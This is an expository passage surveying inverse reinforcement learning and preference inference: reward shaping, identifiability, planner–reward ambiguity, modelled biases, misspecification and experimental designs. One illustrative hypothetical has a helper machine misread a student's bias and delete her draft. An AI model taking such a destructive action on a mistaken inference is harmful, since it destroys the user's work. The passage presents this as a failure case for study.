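Rust's method solves the manager's whole planning problem again for every guess at the payoffs. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a shortcut, which was to calculate how much the actions differ in value from the log odds of the choices, as Liao and colleagues later did for payoffs in games. In A, the log of 67/33 is about 0.7, so moving is worth about 0.7 more than staying. But the observer still does not know whether moving is attractive for its own sake or because of where it leads.

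### Liking B and liking to arrive there

Assign each state any number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. Then add to the reward for each step the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole path, the additions come to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

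Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so the total changes by an amount that depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They also showed that, apart from rescaling the rewards, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further knowledge of the environment. Computer scientists call the operation potential-based shaping and use it to give learning programs extra guidance without changing the best solution to their task.

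With a potential of 0 at A and 10 at B, the two rooms have these rewards:

| | Stay in A | Move from A to B | Stay in B | Move from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original reward** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Shaped reward** | 0 | 9 | 0 | −10 |

Under both rewards, moving from A is 0.9 better than staying, and staying in B is 1.9 better than leaving. Two agents with these rewards would therefore act alike, whether they maximise exactly or follow logit choice. Yet one seems to like being in B, while the other seems to like arriving there and hate leaving.

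Even watching the agents learn may not help. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one with ordinary rewards that starts from different estimates of how good each action is. For a broad class of policies, an observer could not distinguish the two learners by their behaviour. An agent that seems to like arriving in B might only have started with an optimistic guess about what B is like.

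Suppose the observer has recorded the rewards by state and action, as in the table, and the door breaks so that pressing "move" in A leaves the agent in A. The first agent gets nothing from either button and is indifferent. The second keeps pressing "move" for a reward of 9 each time, worth 90 in total. Under logit choice with a precision of 1, the first would press "move" half the time and the second 99.99% of the time.

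The prediction depends on how the observer recorded the reward. If the 9 is for arriving in B, pressing "move" with a broken door earns no reward, and the two agents behave alike again. But the agent's behaviour while the door worked cannot show which record is right, because pressing "move" in A always took it to B.

### Choosing one reward by assumption

Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that, in the economists' model, two rewards that depend on state and action produce the same choice probabilities only if they differ only by shaping with a potential. Economists usually select one of these rewards by assuming that they know the reward for one action, called the anchor action, in every state. In Rust's study, the anchor action was replacing the engine.

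Suppose an observer of the maximum-entropy agent assumes that moving pays 0 in both rooms. The formulas for $Q$ and $\pi$ then give

$$V(A) = 0.9\,V(B) - \log 0.665, \qquad V(B) = 0.9\,V(A) - \log 0.156$$

where 0.665 and 0.156 are the probabilities of moving from A and from B. The solution is about 10.9 for A and 11.7 for B, which implies that staying pays 0 in A and 1 in B. This is the original reward. If the observer instead assumes that staying pays 0 in both rooms, the same method gives 9 for moving to B and −10 for leaving it, which is exactly the shaped reward.

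Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. That is true when fitting the data, but the anchor also determines what the observer will predict when the door breaks, so it needs support from outside the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) allows other normalisations, such as fixing the average reward in each state. A researcher studying doctors' decisions could set that average using recorded outcomes under standard care.

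In 2017, Justin Fu and coauthors tried to learn the split between reward and potential from the data. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's steps from simulated ones, using a score that combines a reward and a shaping term. Kang shows that even if training succeeds perfectly, the observer learns only the log of the agent's choice probabilities from the score, which Hotz and Miller's method already used. To recover the reward, the observer also needs the reward to depend only on the state, each action to have only one possible result in a given state, and the states to be sufficiently connected.

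The data can contradict the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. If the agent were rewarded only for being in a room, it would be equally likely to spend the next step in B whichever room it was in now. The probability is 67% from A and 84% from B, so no reward that depends only on the state fits.

### What each behavioural model identifies

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain the ambiguity by counting. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent probabilities. That leaves $n$ numbers undetermined, one per state. In the two rooms, the observer has two probabilities for four rewards. Cao and colleagues prove that under maximum causal entropy the observer can choose any value function $v$ and find exactly one reward that fits both it and the policy.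 With an entropy weight of 1, it is

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Setting $v$ to zero everywhere makes the reward equal to the log of the policy: −1.09 for staying in A, −0.41 for moving to B, −0.17 for staying in B and −1.86 for leaving. An agent with these rewards has no reason to plan, because every state has the same value. Cao and colleagues note that many maximum-entropy methods implicitly set $v$ to zero. These methods assume that the probability of a whole path rises exponentially with its total reward, which in effect treats the agent as short-sighted.

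*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares the three standard behavioural models and lets rewards depend on the next state as well. It assumes that the observer knows the full policy, the transitions, the discount factor and any noise parameter.

| Behavioural model | What the policy reveals in the same environment | Changes to the reward it cannot reveal |
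|---|---|---|
| **Exact maximisation** | Which policies are best | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| **Logit choice** | How all policies rank | Shaping, and shifts between next states that keep each action's expected reward the same |
| **Maximum causal entropy** | How all policies rank | The same as for logit choice |

Exact maximisation reveals less because the agent never shows how bad its rejected options are. Suppose leaving B gives a reward of −1,000 instead of 0. An exact maximiser behaves as before, even though it was indifferent between staying in A for ever and going back and forth under the original reward, and now strongly prefers staying in A. A logit agent would almost stop leaving B, so the observer would notice the change. Even the result in the first row of the table holds only if the agent uses all of its best actions. If it always breaks ties the same way,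 the observer cannot tell indifference from preference.

The guarantees in the table do not carry over to new environments. Skalse and Abate prove that under all three models, if the transitions change at all, some rewards that fitted the old behaviour will make different policies optimal in the new environment. For example, a potential of 1,000 at B makes the reward 900 for moving there, −99 for staying and −1,000 for leaving. This has no effect on behaviour while the door works. But if the door fails once in every hundred attempts to leave A, an agent with these rewards does best to walk in and out of B for ever, while the original agent would stay in B. This example is close to a worst case, and an observer with good reason to think that rewards are small could rule it out.

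Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. With a potential of −10 at B, staying there gives a reward of 2 and leaving gives 10. An agent with this reward stays if its discount factor is 0.9 but leaves if it is 0.5, whereas an agent with the original reward stays in both cases. Cao and colleagues show that observing the same agent under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant.

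### Feasible sets and degrees of compatibility

As with payoffs in games, an observer can report the feasible set of rewards instead of choosing a single reward. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) define this set as all bounded rewards under which the observed policy is optimal, and show that learning it is impractical when there are many states.

Their proof uses a very simple kind of problem. Suppose there are a million states with two buttons each, and the observer knows that the first button gives the same reward $\theta$ in every state and the second gives none. If the agent always presses the first button, $\theta$ can be anything from 0 to 1. If it presses the second in just one state, only $\theta = 0$ makes its behaviour optimal. The observer therefore has to check every state to be sure of the feasible set.

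Lazzati and colleagues propose to measure how well a reward fits by how much the agent loses under it:

$$\text{loss}(r) = \max_\pi J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_{\text{observed}})$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward from policy $\pi$. In their example, a person who can have a muffin, a cake or a soup eats the muffin. One candidate reward gives 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup. Another gives 1 to the cake and 0 to the other two. The feasible set excludes both, but the loss is 0.01 under the first and 1 under the second, so the first is a much better description of the person's tastes. With the million states, if each is equally likely, pressing the wrong button in one of them costs the agent only a millionth of $\theta$.

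Their algorithm tests one candidate reward at a time to decide whether its loss is below a chosen threshold. When a few features describe the environment, how much data the algorithm needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states. This makes the approach practical for problems like driving, but the ambiguity remains. A constant reward has a loss of zero, and dividing any reward by 100 divides its loss by 100. Shaping adds the same amount to every policy's total and so leaves the loss unchanged, which means the loss cannot distinguish an agent that likes B from one that likes arriving there.

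### When the ambiguity is harmless

The observer can answer some questions without knowing which reward is the true one. Suppose an agent starts in A, and the observer wants to know how much better it is for the agent to move to B and stay there than to remain in A. The original and shaped rewards both give totals of 9 for moving and 0 for remaining. The log of the maximum-entropy agent's policy, used as a reward, gives −1.94 and −10.94, so the difference is 9 under all three.

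van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that this always works under the maximum-entropy model, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. An observer can therefore compare policies by using the log of the agent's choice probabilities as if it were the reward. van der Laan and colleagues show how to put confidence intervals on the results. The same substitution predicts how the agent would behave if it lost some of its options, provided that the remaining ones still led where they had before. Removing a button is harmless in this sense, but rewiring one is not.

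The ambiguity does matter if the observer wants to predict behaviour after such a rewiring, or to know what the agent values. An agent that likes being in B has different true utilities from one that likes arriving there, but the behaviour observed in the original rooms fits both equally well, even if the behavioural model is exactly right. A good fit also doesn't show that the model is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that for any policy that takes every action with positive probability, there is a reward that makes the maximum-entropy model fit.

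## Separating what an agent wants from how well it pursues it

So far, the observer has mostly known how the agent turns utilities into actions and has had to infer only the utilities. With real agents, the observer usually has to guess both, and a mistake about one can cancel out a mistake about the other.

Suppose 30% of the players in Ann and Bob's dilemma cooperate, and each thinks the other equally likely to cooperate or defect. Under logit choice, the log of the odds of defecting equals the precision times the utility gained by defecting, so

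$$\lambda\,(U_D - U_C) = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.847$$

Selfish players expect 3 dollars from defecting and 1.5 from cooperating. The gap is 1.5, so a precision of 0.847/1.5, or about 0.56, fits exactly. Now suppose the players give each of the other's dollars a weight of $\alpha$. The other player can expect 4 dollars if they cooperate and 0.5 if they defect, so the gap becomes

$$(3 + 0.5\alpha) - (1.5 + 4\alpha) = 1.5 - 3.5\alpha$$

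With a precision of 2, the gap has to be about 0.42, which makes $\alpha$ about 0.31. This is the trade-off between kindness and precision from the first section, and many other combinations fit equally well:

| Weight on the other's dollars | Precision | Kind of player |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.26 | Spiteful and very careless |
| 0 | 0.56 | Selfish and careless |
| 0.31 | 2 | Fairly kind and more careful |
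| 1 | −0.42 | Fully altruistic, but tends to choose the worse option |

A negative precision describes players who choose an option more often the worse they think it is. Few people would believe the last row, but the cooperation rate provides no evidence against it. The earlier upper limit of 3/7 on $\alpha$ for players who cooperate less than half the time relied on the assumption that people tend to do what they prefer.

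### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy and the environment, which sets aside the difficulty of collecting data.

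For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is that a planner can produce the same policy whatever reward function it receives. Even perfect knowledge of an agent's behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions. It also rules out few planners, only those that can't produce the policy from any reward function.

Suppose Bob moves first and Ann always matches his move. At least five pairs explain what she does:

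| Ann's planner | Ann's reward |
|---|---|
| Choose the best action | The inequality-averse utilities from earlier |
| Match Bob, whatever the rewards are | 0 for everything |
| Choose the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for matching Bob, 0 otherwise |
| Choose the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for matching Bob, 0 otherwise |
| Choose the worst action | The inequality-averse utilities with their signs reversed |

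The top row gives the natural explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three pairs degenerate and name their planners indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy. These pairs only restate the policy as a planner or a reward. The pair in the bottom row is worse, since it implies that Ann loves inequality and always fails to get it.

Watching an agent in different environments can reduce the shaping ambiguity described in the last section. It won't necessarily help separate what the agent wants from how well it pursues it, because the planner may respond to each new environment in any way.

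The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on Ann's behalf. An assistant's regret is how much less total reward she gets from the policy it follows than from the best one. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and coauthors, which implies that whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. Reversing the reward from $R$ to $-R$ turns the worst policy into the best one, so the assistant's regrets under $R$ and $-R$ add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, and at least one of them must be half the gap or more. With two buttons and rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2, and an assistant that tosses a coin limits its regret to 1. This is a worst case, and an assistant with good reason to think $R$ likelier than $-R$ can expect to do better. But Ann's behaviour can't provide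 that reason unless the assistant already assumes something about her planner.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help the observer rule out the strange ones, however contrived they seem. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

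Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair gives the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair is only the policy plus a few lines of code, such as "ignore the reward and do this", so the degenerate pairs are always among the simplest that fit. The reversed pair is about as simple as the natural one because it adds only two minus signs.

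The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for Ann's true planner and reward, and every other pair takes millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward or reversing a sign, take little code. The result follows almost immediately from this requirement, so it is only as good as the requirement. The requirement seems fair because ordinary languages meet it, and anyone inventing a language that favoured the true pair would already have to know that pair.

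It is less clear how much code counts as a small amount. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so if two minus signs add ten bits, the natural pair is about a thousand times likelier than the reversed one. But the reversed pair may not need any extra bits. A program that lists what Ann loses in each outcome and picks the smallest number is as short as one that lists what she gains and picks the largest. An observer who read the list of losses as her reward would then have the reversed pair.

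Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would count against it. They give several reasons:

- A reasonable pair has to specify each bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.
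- People disagree about what is rational. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with participants about a well-known puzzle of choice under risk, some changed their minds.
- Nobody has found a simple way to get from behaviour to goals, despite a long search.

These reasons do not prove the conjecture. A person's goals and biases might be the shortest description of their behaviour, since "wants money and is impatient" takes less space than a list of every choice. The reasonable pair would then be about as simple as any other, but it would only tie with the degenerate pairs, because an indifferent planner can contain the same short description and be paired with a reward of zero. So simplicity would not pick out the reasonable pair even if the conjecture were false.

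Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, which Armstrong and Mindermann show runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could still treat Ann as indifferent in some situations and greedy in the others, choosing the split to balance the complexity.

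### Assuming a known bias

To infer what an agent wants from its behaviour, researchers have to assume something about how it plans. One approach is to build in biases that psychologists have documented. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long tasks take can infer that the student wanted to finish on time. If the observer blames impatience instead, they might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and a machine designed to help might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

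*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) infers preferences, false beliefs and impatience together. Its agents choose with logit noise and may discount hyperbolically, so that an outcome $d$ steps away counts for only $1/(1+kd)$ of its value. Such agents can change their minds as they get closer to an outcome. Suppose $k=1$, a doughnut is worth 10 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 15. When the doughnut is three steps away and the café four, their discounted values are 10/4 = 2.5 and 15/5 = 3, so the agent sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop the values are 10 and 15/2 = 7.5, so it goes in. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee this change, while a "sophisticated" one does and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

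The observer starts with a uniform prior over each feature of the agent, including its utilities, beliefs, impatience and noise, and updates the prior after watching it walk around. In one example, the agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A model that assumed the agent was consistent inferred that it preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a 0.59 probability that it preferred the café, and this rose when the prior made heavy noise less likely. That is close to even odds, which seems right for three meals.

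They also asked 120 people to explain the routes of a naive and a sophisticated agent, after showing them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. Participants gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This is good evidence that the model's inferences about others are much like people's, but people could all share the same mistaken assumption.

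A known bias can even help an observer infer what an agent wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent walks away from a hole whatever the rewards beyond it are worth, so the observer learns nothing about them from its choice. An optimistic agent risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which shows the observer which one it prefers. But knowing the bias is not always enough. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the behaviour of agents who discount hyperbolically, or in other non-exponential ways, generally reveals too little about their reward to identify the policy that is best for them.

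### Learning the planner

People have many biases, and the observer may not know which ones affect their behaviour, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated 12 kinds of agent looking for rewards in small mazes. Some planned perfectly, some were impatient or short-sighted, and some were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half of the 12 kinds also chose with logit noise. The researchers modelled the agent's planner with a neural network, and adjusted the network and the inferred rewards until the two together matched the agent's behaviour.

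They compared several assumptions. In some versions, they trained the network in advance to imitate a perfect or noisy planner and then kept it fixed. In another, they gave it the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 mazes, so that it could learn the agent's habits there and use them to infer the rewards in the rest. In a third, they gave it no true rewards but initialized it as a nearly perfect planner.

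| Assumption about the planner | Reward earned, as a share of the maximum | Correct predictions of a perfect planner's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 67% | 61% |
| Logit noise | 80% | 60% |
| Learned from mazes with known rewards | 90% | 62% |
| Learned, starting from a nearly perfect planner | 86% | 64% |
| Learned, with no such start | 3% | 72% |

The middle column shows how well a perfect planner pursuing the inferred reward would score on the agent's true reward, averaged over all 12 kinds of agent. Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions, but only when the researchers gave the network a suitable starting point. Without one, the network was the best method at predicting the agent's moves but the worst at inferring what the agent wanted, and almost useless for that purpose.

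When the agent planned perfectly, Shah and colleagues earned 98% of the reward by calculating its plans exactly, compared with 87% when they learned the planner from mazes with known rewards. But the exact method earned only 9% when the agent added logit noise that the method did not account for. They concluded that learning a planner could work but would need better networks. They tested it only on simulated agents in simple mazes.

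### Assumptions that behaviour cannot confirm

Shah and colleagues' method assumes that the agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. This does not exclude the reversed pair, since Ann could try to fail in every task, so the observer must also assume either that the agent is close to optimal or that its reward is known in some tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these normative, because they concern what counts as roughly rational and cannot come from observation alone. They think people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and what mistakes they make.

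A second task with a known reward would let the observer tell the players in the running example apart. Suppose each player also chooses between two sums for herself that differ by 1.5 dollars, and the observer assumes that everyone wants the larger one. Selfish players with a precision of 0.56 would take the smaller sum 30% of the time, while the kinder players with a precision of 2 would take it 5% of the time. The observer can then work out $\alpha$, as long as the players are equally careful in both tasks.

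*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) makes a weaker assumption about several imperfect agents who share a reward. The observer specifies an upper limit on how far each agent's behaviour falls short of the best. The feasible set then contains every reward under which all the agents stay within their limits.

Suppose a player who cooperates 30% of the time loses at most 0.3 per round, measured in her own utility, by not always choosing the better action. If defecting is better for her, she loses $0.3(1.5 - 3.5\alpha)$ on average, so $\alpha$ must be at least 0.14. If cooperating is better, she loses $0.7(3.5\alpha - 1.5)$, so $\alpha$ can be at most 0.55. If a second player with the same values and the same limit cooperates 90% of the time, $\alpha$ must be at least 0.33, which narrows the range to between 0.33 and 0.55. The observer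 can infer this range without assuming logit choice or any other particular kind of error.

Kim and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the right set of rewards from enough imperfect agents, even if none is close to optimal. The agents must cover enough different situations, and the declared limits must be correct and nearly tight. In one test, each agent knew only one of 20 shortcuts through a grid. The truly best policy fell short by an average of 0.39 under the reward recovered from one agent, but by only 0.04 under the reward recovered from 20. A maximum-entropy method stayed at about 0.55 because it treated the agents' common mistakes as preferences.

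They also trained a small language model on answers from five imperfect sources, each of which could use only one of five arithmetic tools. The model rated a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time, compared with 32% on average for the maximum-entropy method.

In practice the observer may not know the limits. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking the results, but limits that are too tight will exclude the true reward. A constant reward can also remain feasible, so the observer needs a rule for choosing among the feasible rewards. Kim and colleagues choose the reward under which the agents most outperform some policy known to be much worse.

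### Which mistakes in the model matter

Any of these assumptions may be slightly wrong, which statisticians call misspecification. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors still let the observer infer a usable reward. They assume the observer sees the whole policy, and check whether the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one, or ranks all policies the same way.

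An observer who assumes logit choice but has the wrong precision still ranks all policies correctly. If the agent follows some other rule, the observer still identifies the best actions as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. The maximum-entropy model also ranks policies correctly when only its entropy weight is wrong. An observer who assumes exact maximisation can tolerate no error, because they treat everything the agent does as optimal.

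An error in precision that is harmless in the situation the observer has watched can lead to wrong predictions in another. In the running dilemma, an observer who uses a precision of 0.56 when the true value is 2 correctly infers that defecting is better for the players at even odds, but also concludes that $\alpha$ is 0 when it is 0.31. If a player could give up 1 dollar to give Bob 4, the observer would expect her to prefer keeping it. She would actually prefer to give, because Bob's 4 dollars are worth 1.24 to her.

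Mistakes about the discount factor or the effects of actions are more dangerous. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, if they rank all policies the same way, to 1, if they rank them in opposite ways. For all three standard models, an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can put the inferred reward at least 0.5 away from the true one, about as far as an unrelated reward would typically be.

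Suppose an agent can go straight to its goal or stop at a station on the way, and stopping reduces its reward by 1. It goes straight there. The observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and considers a reward that also adds 900 for reaching the station and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it a step later. These extra terms are a form of shaping and cancel when the discount factor is 0.9, so this reward also fits the behaviour. But if the agent's real discount factor is 0.89, the extra terms add up to 900 − 890 = 10. An observer who chose this reward would advise the agent to stop at the station, for a net gain of 9, when the agent wants to go straight to its goal.

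Errors about the effects of actions work similarly. Suppose someone who steps right on a slippery floor is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. A reward of 1 for each of these moves has the same average as a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. If the floor is not actually slippery, the step always goes straight right, which earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

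Skalse and Abate also prove that if small changes in the reward cause only small changes in behaviour, as under logit choice, then some small errors in the observed behaviour will cause large errors in the inferred reward. If the observed share of players who cooperate rises from 49.9% to 50.1%, the observer switches from inferring that defecting is slightly better for them to inferring that cooperating is. The two inferred rewards rank the actions in opposite orders, though the behaviour hardly differs. Excluding rewards near zero does not solve the problem, because a large reward can still consist almost entirely of shaping terms that do not affect behaviour.

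These results concern worst cases, and an observer with good reason to think that rewards are small could again rule out the one at the station. Experimental results are less pessimistic. According to Skalse and Abate, Lawrence Chan and coauthors simulated many biases from psychology and found that a wrong behavioural model could cause large errors, but that a more accurate one reduced them.

### What would make one explanation true

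An observer comparing explanations of Ann's behaviour usually assumes that one of them is right. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where the explanations differ in how a person reaches a decision. Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a strong hand that loses only if he has two particular cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has judged her chances from the cards, or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants him to win, and has judged from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites, yet she acts sensibly on her estimate in both cases.

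If Alice were a computer program, the observer could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she is likely to win or to lose. But the observer would have to be sure that a variable called "chance of winning" represents that, and a human brain has no such labels. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is a little loose, because what Alice wants is a fact about her, if it is anything. A value judgement enters more clearly when a person's choices conflict and someone has to decide which were mistakes.

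Suppose Ann can choose how much she and Bob are each paid. If the options are 3 dollars each, or 5 dollars for her and nothing for Bob, she takes whichever is listed first. She always prefers 3 dollars each to 1 dollar each. Economists have argued about such cases because they want to know which policies make people better off.

In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge a person's welfare without first finding their true utilities. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", such as the order of the list, which may affect a choice but which the analyst considers irrelevant to the options' value. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the other, under any conditions, when both are available. By this standard, 3 dollars each is better for Ann than 1 dollar each, but 3 dollars each is neither better nor worse than 5 for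 her alone, because she sometimes chooses each when both are available. The analyst may disregard a choice if other evidence shows that the person misunderstood the options, as when American visitors to London look the wrong way and step in front of a car.

This avoids splitting Ann's behaviour into a planner and a reward, but it can leave much of her ranking undecided. Each new condition under which her choices change removes a comparison, so unless the analyst discards some choices, more data can only make the ranking less complete. The analyst must also decide what counts as a condition. If Ann thought it polite to take the first offer, the order would be part of what she was choosing, just as being the last apple in the bowl is part of the choice in Sen's example.

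In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised a more ambitious project, the attempt to "purify" a person's choices by removing the mistakes. They argued that many behavioural economists picture a person as an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that makes mistakes. In their example, a man in a cafeteria takes cake when it is at the front of the display and fruit when it is not. Even with unlimited attention, memory and self-control, he might find cake more appealing when it is at the front. That would not be an error of reasoning, so correcting his errors would not reveal which he really prefers.

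The criticism has less force against Bernheim and Rangel's basic ranking, which would leave cake and fruit unranked, and more if the analyst discards choices to fill the gaps. Bernheim has since accepted that people may form their judgements on the spot and that these may depend on context. He still thinks an analyst can identify some mistakes, such as misunderstanding what is on offer, without knowing the person's true preferences. Hausman replied to the critics that one can correct someone's false beliefs and ask what they would then prefer without assuming they have a perfectly consistent agent inside them. Sugden would rather judge policies by the opportunities they give people than by how well they satisfy preferences, so he does not have to pick among Ann's conflicting choices.

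Bernheim and Hausman seem right that some mistakes can be identified, but an agent may not have a complete set of utilities even once those mistakes are removed. If Ann cooperated because she misread the payment table, the observer can show her the table again and see whether she changes her mind. But if she is generous on some days and selfish on others, and stands by both choices, she may have made no mistake. A weight of 0.31 on Bob's dollars could then fit her average behaviour without describing what she values on any particular day.

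## Changing the situation to tell utilities apart

In the running dilemma, a cooperation rate of 30% is equally consistent with selfish players who have a precision of 0.56 and with kinder players who value each dollar the other player receives at 31 cents and have a precision of 2. A small change to the payments can distinguish between the two.

### Doubling what the other player gets

Suppose the experimenter doubles whatever Bob receives when Ann cooperates, and changes nothing else. Bob now gets 6 dollars instead of 3 if he cooperates too, and 10 instead of 5 if he defects. Ann's own payments are the same as before, and she still gives Bob even odds of cooperating. On average, her cooperation now brings him 8 dollars instead of 4, and her defection still brings him 0.5. If she gives his dollars a weight of $\alpha$, defecting gains her

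$$(3 + 0.5\alpha) - (1.5 + 8\alpha) = 1.5 - 7.5\alpha$$

A selfish Ann still gains 1.5 by defecting, so she still cooperates 30% of the time. For the kinder Ann, whose weight is 0.308 before rounding, the gain becomes a loss of about 0.81. With a precision of 2, she cooperates with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2 \times 0.81}} \approx 0.83$$

The change also separates the more extreme explanations from the last section:

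| Kind of player | Weight on the other's dollars | Precision | Cooperation before | Cooperation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful and very careless | −0.5 | 0.26 | 30% | 20% |
| Selfish and careless | 0 | 0.56 | 30% | 30% |
| Fairly kind and more careful | 0.31 | 2 | 30% | 83% |
| Fully altruistic, but tends to choose the worse option | 1 | −0.42 | 30% | 7% |

The log odds of defecting fall by $4\lambda\alpha$ between the two games, so the two cooperation rates together determine the weight and the precision.

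This also means some weight and precision will fit almost any pair of rates, even if the players' utilities have a different form. Players with the inequality-averse utilities from earlier and a precision of 0.68 would cooperate 30% of the time before the change but only 10% after it, because cooperating now puts them further behind. An observer who assumed the linear form would infer a weight of 1.5 and a precision of −0.23. The negative precision ought to make the observer doubt the linear form, but a third set of payments would be a better check.

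A change in Ann's beliefs about Bob could not explain a rise to 83%. Her beliefs could also shift, because Bob now gains 4 dollars instead of 2 by defecting on a cooperator, and she may notice. But a selfish Ann with a precision of 0.56 cooperates between 24% and 36% of the time, whatever she expects Bob to do.

Differences between people could also explain the cooperation rates. Suppose every player maximises exactly, but some are kinder than others. Players with a kindness weight above 3/7 cooperate in the original game, and those with a weight above 1/5 cooperate in the new one. If 30% of players have weights above 3/7 and another 53% have weights between 1/5 and 3/7, the observer sees the same rates, 30% in the original game and 83% in the new one. To tell whether players are careless or differ in kindness, the observer has to watch the same people play several times.

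### What a second environment removes

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how much of an agent's reward an observer can infer when free to choose where each action leads. They assume that the agent maximises its reward exactly and that this reward depends only on the agent's state. No experiment can reveal the reward's unit and zero, or rule out a constant reward. They call this ambiguity representational and regard it as mostly superficial. They call the remaining ambiguity experimental, because a better choice of environments can remove it.

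In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a particular square. It may care only about that square, or it may also like another square it passes on the way. The observer can find out by moving the walls. If the agent settles for the nearer square when that square is at most 4 steps away and the other is at least 11, the observer also learns something about how much it likes each.

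An experimenter with complete control over the environment needs only a few environments to measure an agent's rewards. To find the agent's favourite state, she pairs up the states and lets the agent stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. Each round eliminates half the candidates. The same method finds the state it likes least. In every remaining state, she then offers a choice between staying there and a lottery over the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. This is the von Neumann–Morgenstern measurement from the first section, done for all states at once. With 1,000 states, fewer than 30 environments would determine every reward to within 1% of the range.

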